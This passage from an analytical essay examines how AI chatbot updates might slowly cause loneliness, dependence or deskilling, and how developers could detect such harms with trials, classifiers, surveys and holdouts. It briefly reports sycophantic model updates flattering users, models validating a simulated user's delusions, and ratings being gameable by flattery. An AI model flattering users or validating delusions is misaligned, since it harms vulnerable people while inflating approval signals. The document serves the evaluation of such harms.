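Loneliness and dependence are more plausible examples of harm that builds slowly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes one of the first long trials, a four-week study of 981 people that researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began in late 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on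 the chatbot and problematic use.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, discussed several differences between these conditions. The revised version, from October, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes on average, and many news reports repeated this result.

The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this correlation has the same weakness as the comparison of heavy and light listeners at Pandora. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and therefore spend more time with a chatbot. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start does not correct for later events.

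Participants were on average slightly less lonely at the end than at the beginning. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no control group to show whether they would have become less lonely anyway. People used it for only about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether talking to a chatbot for several hours a day helps or harms someone.

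### Twenty-eight days of personal conversations

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) report a much larger French trial with a control group, unlike the MIT trial. They asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. They found that the conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. People in this group also ate dinner alone more often.

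In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a study of 12,365 participants, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that the treatment group rated their conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. A company that asked people after each conversation how it had gone would have seen a success. The comparison of ratings is less reliable than the study's other results because people in the control group chose for themselves whether to have such conversations.

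The researchers published their methods and the outcomes they would measure in advance, in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), so they could not choose afterwards which results to emphasise. They did not predict whether using AI would improve or harm well-being. Talking things through with it every day might help people understand their problems or encourage them to brood. It might also give them the confidence to see friends, or replace those friends. The extra dinners eaten alone suggest that replacement was at least part of the explanation.

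The size of the trial makes the direction of the effect more convincing, but it also means that a significant effect can be small. With n people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. The plan assumed 4,000 people in each group after dropouts, which gives 0.06. If answers on a loneliness scale from 0 to 10 had a standard deviation of 2, that would be about an eighth of a point. An effect of this size would be hard to notice in one person but could still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

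Dropout could produce an error about as large. Suppose that the conversations have no effect, that 5,000 people in each group have an average loneliness of 4.0, and that 1,000 leave each group before the end. In the control group, those who leave are typical. In the treatment group they average 3.5, because sociable people find it hardest to make time for a daily chat. The remaining 4,000 treated people then average

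(5,000 × 4.0 − 1,000 × 3.5) / 4,000 = 4.125,

and the conversations seem to have made people lonelier by an eighth of a point. Comparing the number of dropouts would not reveal the problem, because it is the same in both groups. The plan adjusts for each person's loneliness at the start, which would remove most of this error, and an earlier pilot with 1,000 people found no difference in dropout. What remains is the possibility that people left because of how their month was going.

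A harder problem is that the researchers told people to have the conversations. People who seek out such conversations may benefit more, or become more dependent, than people who would never choose to discuss their feelings with a chatbot and may find it a chore. The control group had no daily task, so writing about one's worries in a diary might have had the same effect. Participants also reported their own loneliness, knowing whether they had been asked to talk to an AI. Reports of eating dinner alone are less open to interpretation than reports of a feeling, but they also rely on participants' memories.

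### Two weeks without an assistant

Researchers can also avoid assigning unwanted use by taking the assistant away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, in the control group, one day. The one-day break made the two groups' experiences more alike than if the control group had carried on as usual.

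After the two weeks, the treatment group was less lonely than the control group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). It had also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 and −0.3 to −0.03, so both effects could be close to zero, and the apparent growth could easily be due to chance.

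If the effect outlasts the treatment, it resembles the carryover from which Google measured ad blindness. People may have got back into the habit of asking a colleague or friend, since many participants said they had turned to other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an AI.

Most of the users had not been using ChatGPT for company, since 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use. This makes the harm difficult to find by reading conversations. Each one might be a quick and accurate answer to a question about a spreadsheet, and the user would be right to give it a thumbs-up. The harm would come from not having talked to a colleague instead. A company that looked for loneliness only among people who talk to its assistant about their feelings would miss this harm.

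The experiment also has limits. People who agree to go without AI for two weeks may be unusually worried about how much they use it, and they may expect to feel better. Two weeks is too short to show whether they would find new ways to replace the assistant.

### A year of observation

No randomised trial described here lasted longer than a month. The longer-term evidence comes from following people who choose how much to use a chatbot. A study in the journal Psychological Science followed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this use seemed to make them lonelier over time.

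Surveying the same people repeatedly is better than surveying them once, because researchers can check whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. If people who start using a chatbot for company later become lonelier than similar people who do not, that is some evidence that the chatbot contributed. But a confounder such as bereavement could still cause both the chatbot use and the loneliness. Someone may turn to a chatbot within days of a death and feel loneliest months later, when friends have stopped calling.

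Researchers at Aalto University in Finland studied nearly 2,000 users of Replika, an app that provides an AI friend or partner. They compared what these users posted on Reddit in the year before they first mentioned Replika and in the year after. Rambler's *Ученые проверили, спасает ли дружба с ИИ от одиночества* reports that their posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. The researchers also interviewed 18 people, who said they had turned to the AI when they were lonely, bereaved or going through a separation. Users' posts might therefore have become sadder even without Replika.

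Another weakness of such studies is that people do not always report their own use accurately. Stanford University researchers studied more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Just under 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). More than 80% of the transcripts the team examined involved emotional or social support. Heavy use was correlated with lower well-being among people with few friends and relatives to confide in. As in the MIT trial, causation could run in either direction.

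### Evidence of relief, and of no effect

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the Journal of Consumer Research, reports that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In one of the studies, participants rated their loneliness before and after talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, the friendly chatbot had the largest effect, one that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. The researchers also found a benefit when people had such a conversation every day for a week.

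People in every group spent 15 minutes typing, so the difference between chatbots is more than a placebo effect of being in a study. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* also tested whether feeling heard explained the difference. It mostly measures how people feel right after a conversation, and a chatbot could improve that every evening without making anyone less lonely by the end of the term.

For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students in a trial messaged a supportive chatbot, messaged another student or wrote a short journal entry, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students' mood improved after they talked to the chatbot. But two weeks later, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports.

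After the trial, the students paired with another student were the most likely to keep up the habit, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal. Ranking the three by retention correctly puts the human partner first, but it also puts the chatbot above the journal, although neither had made people less lonely.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes another trial, which assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day with either a companion chatbot or word games. After 21 days, the trial found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. By the formula above, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one if it adjusts for people's earlier answers. The French trial could detect effects about a seventh as large.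 The result therefore makes a large effect over three weeks unlikely, but it does not contradict the French one.

These trials also compared chatbots with different things.

| Trial | Length | What people did instead | Loneliness or social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Whatever they usually did, including using AI | Worse with daily personal conversations |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days | Managed without AI assistants | Worse with normal use |
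| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Played word games | No significant difference |
| Students, in UBC News | 2 weeks | Texted another student or kept a journal | Improved only with another student |

A chatbot is likely to do more harm if it replaces dinner with a friend than if it replaces an evening alone. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported feeling less lonely. Without a control group, this could have other causes. But older people who live alone may well have less company to lose than the average French adult.

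Benefits and harms can therefore exist side by side and nearly cancel out. Suppose that conversations with a chatbot reduce loneliness by 0.3 points among the 20% of users who would otherwise be alone, and increase it by 0.1 points among the other 80%, who see less of their friends. The average effect is

0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.02 points,

which almost any trial would report as no significant effect. The French researchers planned to compare people who were lonely at the start with people who were not, and that comparison is more useful than the average to a company deciding whom its assistant should encourage to talk.

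### Results that arrive after the model has changed

By the time researchers publish a trial, the chatbot they studied may no longer exist. The students in Bastani and colleagues' experiment used GPT-4, and the MIT trial took place before both the sycophantic update and GPT-5. When OpenAI described the sycophantic update in May 2025, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that pace, a person who used ChatGPT throughout a 12-month study would have talked to about five versions.

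Year-long studies therefore measure the effect of using whatever the company offered during that time, much as Facebook's two-year test measured the effect of going without a changing set of filters. They provide evidence about the effects of habitually using an assistant, which may matter more than the details of any version, but much less evidence about whether next month's update will help or harm users. Companies could randomly assign users to a more or less agreeable version and maintain that difference as the underlying model improves, but none of the trials above did so.

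## Choosing health signals when AI harm takes months to appear

A company that updates its assistant every two or three months can't wait a year to learn how each version affects people, so it has to rely on health signals during the staged rollout. There is a simple argument against trusting those signals, with three premises:

- companies decide on a rollout using signals that change within days;
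- some harms build up over months;
- signals that are easy to collect, such as approval and return visits, can improve while those harms grow.

If these are true, passing the checks is little evidence that an update is free of slow harm. The more often harmful updates pass, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose that one update in ten does slow harm, and that 90% of harmless updates pass the checks. If 90% of harmful updates also pass, an update that passes still has a 10% chance of being harmful, so the company has learned nothing about its risk of slow harm. If users like the harmful updates better, so that 95% of them pass, the chance rises to 10.5%. Adding a check that stops half of the harmful updates would lower it to about 5%.

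### Testing the premises

OpenAI clearly relied on fast signals in April 2025, when it rolled out its sycophantic update to all users in two days. It also had few slower signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. One of the first warnings came in March, from people who emailed Sam Altman and other leaders about conversations with ChatGPT they found incredible. OpenAI has since started searching for signs of self-harm and distress, so this description fits 2025 better than 2026.

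The claim that harm builds over months has the weakest support. The randomised trials of chatbots and loneliness lasted four weeks at most, and some harms appear at once, such as the lower exam scores of students who had practised with a chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that some people felt the effects of ChatGPT's validation for weeks or months, but that is how long the harm lasted, not how long it took to develop. Slow harm is still plausible because dependence, isolation and loss of skill all involve habits, and Pandora's listeners took more than a year to change their habits.

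There is better evidence, such as the experiments with flattering advice, that approval can rise when people are worse off. Approval can also stay the same when a change protects people. OpenAI added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them.

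Complaints can increase when a company makes its assistant safer. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues on 54,861 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. In the 30 days after the less flattering GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33%. Reddit posters are not typical users, and some may have had good reasons to prefer the old model. But a company using complaints as a health signal would have counted these posts against GPT-5, which psychiatrists considered safer.

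### Early use predicts later use

Experienced experimenters might object that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs, as Netflix's tests and most experts at the industry workshop suggest.

But almost all of that evidence is about use or revenue. Sigerson and colleagues mainly consider how to predict daily active users after six months from a week of clicks, likes and return visits. They mention chatbots only to note that a similar problem may exist there. Suppose an update raises daily use by 1% in the first week, and the increase is still 1% in the sixth month because people have come to depend on the assistant. In a study of reversals, this update would count as a success for short tests. The evidence therefore supports using early engagement to predict later engagement, but it is of very little use for judging welfare.

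The objection is more convincing as a claim about how common harmful updates are. Most updates probably have little effect on anyone's well-being. If only one in 100 causes slow harm, an update is already 99% likely to be harmless before the company runs the checks, and passing them leaves that probability at about 99%.

### How much a week can reveal

A slow effect is hard to detect early because most of it has not happened yet. If it has a half-life of a month, as workshop participants reported for daily active users on social media, the share visible after t days is

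f = 1 − 2^(−t/30).

The number of users a test needs is proportional to 1/f², because halving an effect quadruples the sample required to detect it.

| Day of measurement | Share of the long-run effect | Users needed, compared with the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15% | 45 times as many |
| 14 | 28% | 13 times as many |
| 30 | 50% | 4 times as many |
| 90 | 88% | 1.3 times as many |

Waiting therefore helps far more than adding users. Measuring 100,000 people on day 90 gives as good a chance of detecting the effect as measuring 3.4 million people on day 7.

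Nobody has measured the half-life of dependence on an AI assistant, and it may be longer than a month. If it were three months, only 5% of the effect would be visible after a week, and a one-week test would need about 360 times as many users as a test that could measure the full effect. Some harms may not follow such a curve. A programmer who lets an assistant fix every bug may show no measurable loss of skill until the assistant is unavailable. If the effect is zero on day 7, a one-week test can't detect it, however many users it includes.

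### Counting rare harms

The most serious harms are also rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people.

The estimate describes what people wrote that week, not how many had a diagnosis, and it does not show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's symptoms. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. OpenAI warns that all the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare.

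Suppose an update raises the 0.07% to 0.084%, an increase of one-fifth. For ChatGPT, that would mean another 112,000 people a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, a test needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users in each group. Here that is about 616,000.

This assumes that the company can identify every case without error. In practice it uses a classifier, software that flags conversations with signs of a problem. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of the people who show the signs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others (a specificity of 99.9%). Among a million users of the old version, 700 show the signs. The classifier flags 560 of them, along with 999 people who do not show the signs. With the update, it flags 672 real cases and again 999 others. The total rises by 7%, from 1,559 to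 1,671, although real cases have risen by 20%. The test now needs about 2 million users in each group.

An update can also change the classifier's errors. If the new model mentions mental health more often in ordinary conversations, the classifier's specificity might fall from 99.9% to 99.88%. That would add 200 false flags per million users, more than the 112 extra flags from the real increase. People therefore have to check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations from both versions.

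If the harm is slow as well as rare, the delay multiplies the sample size needed. With a half-life of a month, a test on day 7 would need about 25 million users in each group with perfect identification, and about 88 million with the imperfect classifier.

ChatGPT, the largest assistant, has enough users to detect rare harms that appear immediately. A 1% rollout stage would include 8 million people, and comparing them with as many controls would let the company detect an immediate rise of about 10%. If a harm developed slowly, the same test would probably miss it after a week unless the harm was on course to rise by about two-thirds. An assistant with ten million users could detect a harm in its 1% stage only if the rate nearly doubled immediately.

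*GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that OpenAI measured undesired answers in sensitive conversations during A/B tests. The tests were relatively small and such answers were extremely rare, so the estimates had "wide error bars".

A company can detect a change with fewer conversations if it counts a milder, more common problem. In Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, while milder forms of disempowerment occurred in one in 50 to one in 70, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. If each conversation comes from a different person, detecting a rise of one-fifth takes about 560,000 conversations in each group for the severe problem, but only about 25,000 for a milder one that occurs in one in 60. Search engines face the same trade-off between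 sensitivity and alignment when they choose between clicks and return visits. An update might make many people slightly more reliant on Claude without affecting the few in serious trouble, or the reverse.

### Comparing the candidates

No single signal is fast, closely linked to slow harm and hard to game.

| Signal | When it is available | Link to slow harm | How easy it is to game | How a company could validate it |
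|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | Within hours | Weak, sometimes in the wrong direction | Very easy, by flattering people | Compare with later surveys in the same experiment |
| Return rate | Within days | Unclear, since both usefulness and dependence raise it | Easy, by prolonging conversations or sending reminders | Ask some users to take a break and see how they do |
| Behavioural tests of the model | Before release | Moderate, if the tested behaviour causes the harm | Easy, by training on similar test cases | See whether scores predict users' later outcomes |
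| Classifiers on conversations | Within days | Moderate for visible distress, none for harm outside the chat | Moderate, by avoiding wording that triggers a flag | Have clinicians review samples and follow up with users who agree |
| Delayed surveys | After months | Strong, if the right people answer | Fairly hard | Compare with behaviour, such as time spent with friends |
| Tests of unaided skill | After days or months | Strong, but only for skills | Hard, if the tasks are new | Compare with exams or performance at work |
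| Expert objection | Before release | Depends on what the experts know | Easy to avoid, by choosing agreeable experts | Record objections and check them against later results |

Ratings and return rates are still useful for finding ordinary faults. If people stop using an assistant because it has become slow or inaccurate, the company should know within days. But a rise in ratings or return rates should not offset a worse result on a signal more closely linked to harm.

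Behavioural tests can fit a long conversation into a short time. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user called Lee, whose casual interest in the idea that reality is a simulation grows into a delusion over 116 turns. They tested five models, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well, and Claude urged Lee to log off. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro validated some of his delusions. A company could run such a test before release without exposing vulnerable people to the model.

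The tests can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*. Recent models almost never explicitly encouraged suicide, but they often helped when someone asked for a story or role-play about their own death.

However, Lee is a simulated user with no friendships outside the scripted conversation, so the test cannot show whether a model makes people lonelier over time. Behavioural tests show whether a model does something that people have already identified as harmful. They are better suited to detecting delusion, where the harm is visible in the text, than the loneliness that seemed to follow from ordinary productive use in the two-week deactivation experiment.

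Delayed surveys can detect that kind of harm, and they need fewer people than a search for rare emergencies because everyone who answers provides information. To detect a difference in loneliness of 0.06 standard deviations, roughly what the large French trial could detect, a company needs about 4,400 answers from each group. If 5% of people reply, it must invite about 87,000 per group. A greater difficulty is that the people who reply may differ from those who don't. The results will exaggerate the harm if people who have come to depend on the assistant are the most willing to answer its maker's survey, and understate it if the loneliest people ignore the survey. Offering payment and following up intensively with a small random sample of those who did not reply would help the company estimate this error.

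A test of unaided skill is a more direct measure. The maker of a coding assistant could pay a random sample of users from each group to fix an unfamiliar bug without help, at the start and again after three months. Flattery from the model wouldn't raise the scores, because users take the test without it. Such a test is impractical for many other uses of an assistant, such as advice about a marriage.

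Expert objections are fast but unreliable if companies treat each one as a veto. Suppose ten experts try an update and each has a 5% chance of objecting to a perfectly good one. About 40% of good updates would then draw at least one objection. Requiring two objections would reduce this to about 9%, but could also lead companies to ignore the only expert who understands a problem. When clinicians assessed individual ChatGPT responses for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

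A better response to an objection is to delay the release until someone has tested the concern. When OpenAI's staff said that the April 2025 update felt slightly off, the company could have tested this impression in days by writing a few hundred prompts containing bad ideas and counting how often the old and new models praised them.

### Guardrails and provisional release

With these signals, a company should specify in advance how much harm it needs to rule out. Suppose it decides that an update must not raise the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by more than 0.014 percentage points, one-fifth of the current rate. The whole confidence interval for the increase must then lie below 0.014 percentage points. If the update is harmless, the company needs about 560,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase that large, assuming it identifies users with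 these signs without error.

If the margin refers to the long-run effect, the company also has to adjust it for delay. With a half-life of a month, an update that will eventually reach the full margin of 0.014 points produces a rise of only 0.002 points by day 7. If the company applied the full margin on that day, it would pass updates whose eventual harm was almost seven times the margin. On day 90 the adjusted margin is 0.012 points, which is much easier to test.

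Some comparisons should be with a fixed reference, such as the rate two years ago, rather than with the previous version. If each update may raise the rate by one-fifth, five updates in a row could multiply it by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, without any of them breaking the rule. A fixed reference would prevent this gradual increase. The company would have to rerun the current classifier on the old conversations, because improvements to the classifier would otherwise look like changes in users.

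Given these numbers, the company could compromise between releasing after a week and waiting three months. It would release the update to nearly everyone once it passes the fast checks, but keep a small holdout on the old version. Before the release, it would write down which results on day 30 and day 90 would make it reverse or modify the update. Using the imperfect classifier, it would need about 1.3 million people in the holdout to test the margin on day 90. This is half of what each group would need in an equal split, because the comparison group contains almost all other users and adds hardly any random error. For ChatGPT, 1.3 million is less than 0.2% of weekly users.

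Monitoring without a holdout makes it hard to tell why a health signal changed. Anthropic found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but The Decoder reports that the company could not say why. The models or the mix of users might have changed, or people might have grown comfortable enough with AI to raise more sensitive subjects. Keeping one group of users on the older model over the same period would have helped to separate these explanations.

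Reversing a release also does harm, and the harm increases with time. In posts about ChatGPT and Replika, users described a changed chatbot as "gone" or "someone else", according to Harvard Gazette. Of the posts that expressed such a loss, about 15% of those about ChatGPT and 20% of those about Replika also mentioned mental health. The posts are not clinical assessments, and the people who wrote them may have been struggling already. Still, if a company finds after three months that its assistant makes people dependent, the most dependent users will probably suffer most from a sudden withdrawal. The company may do better to change the model's behaviour gradually and tell people in advance.

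### What developers do now

After withdrawing the sycophantic update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let interested users try some models in an early "alpha" phase and give direct feedback. Volunteers who enjoy testing chatbots may notice an odd personality, but they are unlikely to represent people who turn to one in a crisis.

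In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard set it runs before each release. According to OpenAI, the mental health test checks that a model does not produce disallowed content when the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. The company built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

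The next release showed how hard it is to act on the results. GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable answers in 94.5% of the emotional reliance cases, down from 98.6% for the October version of GPT-5, and in 88.3% of the mental health cases, down from 94.4%. The failure rate roughly quadrupled on the first test and doubled on the second, though the new model still did much better than the August version of GPT-5. The A/B test also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, but a slight improvement on mental health, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI described the declines on the difficult cases as slight, released the model and said it would keep measuring.

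That decision may have been reasonable, because the cases are far harder than ordinary conversations. But a guardrail might have stopped the release, because the A/B test's estimate for emotional reliance pointed towards harm and was imprecise. OpenAI doesn't say in the card how large a decline would have stopped the release, so outsiders can't tell what its promise to block launches requires.

Later tests cover longer and more realistic conversations. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations that broadly represented recent use, replaced the previous model's final answer with one from the new model and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI can therefore estimate how often the new model will produce disallowed content without waiting for people to use it. But the user never replies to the new answer, so the method cannot detect harm that develops as the model and the user influence each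 other. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI instead used simulated users in extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor on all the company's safety evaluations. It warns that these results, which come from difficult cases, do not show how often a problem occurs in typical use. OpenAI applies stricter limits on emotional reliance to users who may be under 18, and trains the model not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed the company's policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

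Anthropic also simulates users. Experts write the persona and tactics, and a Claude model writes the messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model responded appropriately throughout 69% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 90% when it had the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives on claude.ai. Experts who read the transcripts found that its answers were often too long and detailed and sometimes speculated about diagnoses. Anthropic changed the system prompt before release to reduce these problems.

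Here a qualitative signal changed the product. After its own mistake, OpenAI had promised to act on such signals. The change protects people on claude.ai but not necessarily those who use the model through another company's app. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 58% without the system prompt and 96% with it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June 2026 despite some decline in how it handled these conversations, because the system prompt largely fixed the problem.

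Other developers test for the related danger of manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) tracks whether its models could be misused to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause severe harm, and has tested Gemini 3 Pro for this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. A model might do well on such tests and still make people lonelier, because people can start asking a chatbot instead of a colleague without anyone intending to manipulate them.

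In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi criticises OpenAI's mental health measures for counting only whether the model broke the company's policy. This is a serious limitation because some answers that fall short of OpenAI's standards do no damage, and someone can become dependent on an assistant whose every answer meets them. OpenAI's October 2025 update reduced substandard answers by 65% to 80%, but this doesn't show that the number of people harmed fell by the same proportion. To learn how substandard answers relate to harm, OpenAI would have to follow consenting users randomly assigned to different versions and compare their outcomes.

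### Harms that nobody has observed

Even a company willing to pay for all this would often get its results too late. At the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, a new version arrives about every ten weeks, before the day 90 result for the last one. Sigerson and colleagues describe this as a general problem with long experiments on evolving products. They suggest treating a person's outcome as a function of the whole sequence of versions,

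Yₜ(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ),

where Zₜ is the version the person has in period t. The company can then compare two sequences, for example one in which every version encourages users to try a problem themselves first and one in which none does. The result would help it to design the next model, provided that the encouragement still affects people in the same way. It would not show whether the next model has some new fault.

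Holdouts also become harder to defend when the new version is safer. Clinicians found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, so keeping 1% of users on GPT-4o to measure long-run effects would have included about 12,000 such people a week. The company could give safety fixes to everyone and withhold only changes in style or features, but the two are not always separate. GPT-4o's excessive warmth, for example, was both a matter of style and a safety problem. Excluding vulnerable people from the holdout would protect them, but it would also make serious harm harder to detect, because they are the people most likely to experience it.

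The hardest harms to choose a surrogate for are those that have not yet happened or that nobody has recognised. A company cannot validate a surrogate for such a harm, because none of its past experiments measured that outcome. It also cannot safely use a surrogate validated for another harm that has a different mechanism.

As with reversals, finding no cases of a harm provides limited reassurance, and even less when the company does not know how to recognise the harm. If a company follows a million users for six months and finds no cases of a harm it can recognise, the true rate could still be about three in a million, or 2,400 people among 800 million users.

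The remaining option is to reason about how an update could cause harm. For example, a company might reason that if an update offers to write every difficult message, people will write fewer themselves, lose confidence as a result, and after a year avoid hard conversations unless the assistant is available. It can test the first step within a week by counting how many of the assistant's drafts people send unedited. A three-month trial could measure their confidence. The last step would rest on evidence from elsewhere, such as research on how people lose other social skills.

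Each step in the argument can be convincing and the conclusion still wrong. Doctors had good reason to think that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives, but a trial found that the drugs they used increased deaths. If each of three steps independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 51%. That may be enough to justify a delayed survey or a slower rollout, which would do little harm compared with widespread dependence. The same argument is much weaker support for declaring an update safe, because ruling out one route to harm doesn't rule out the others.
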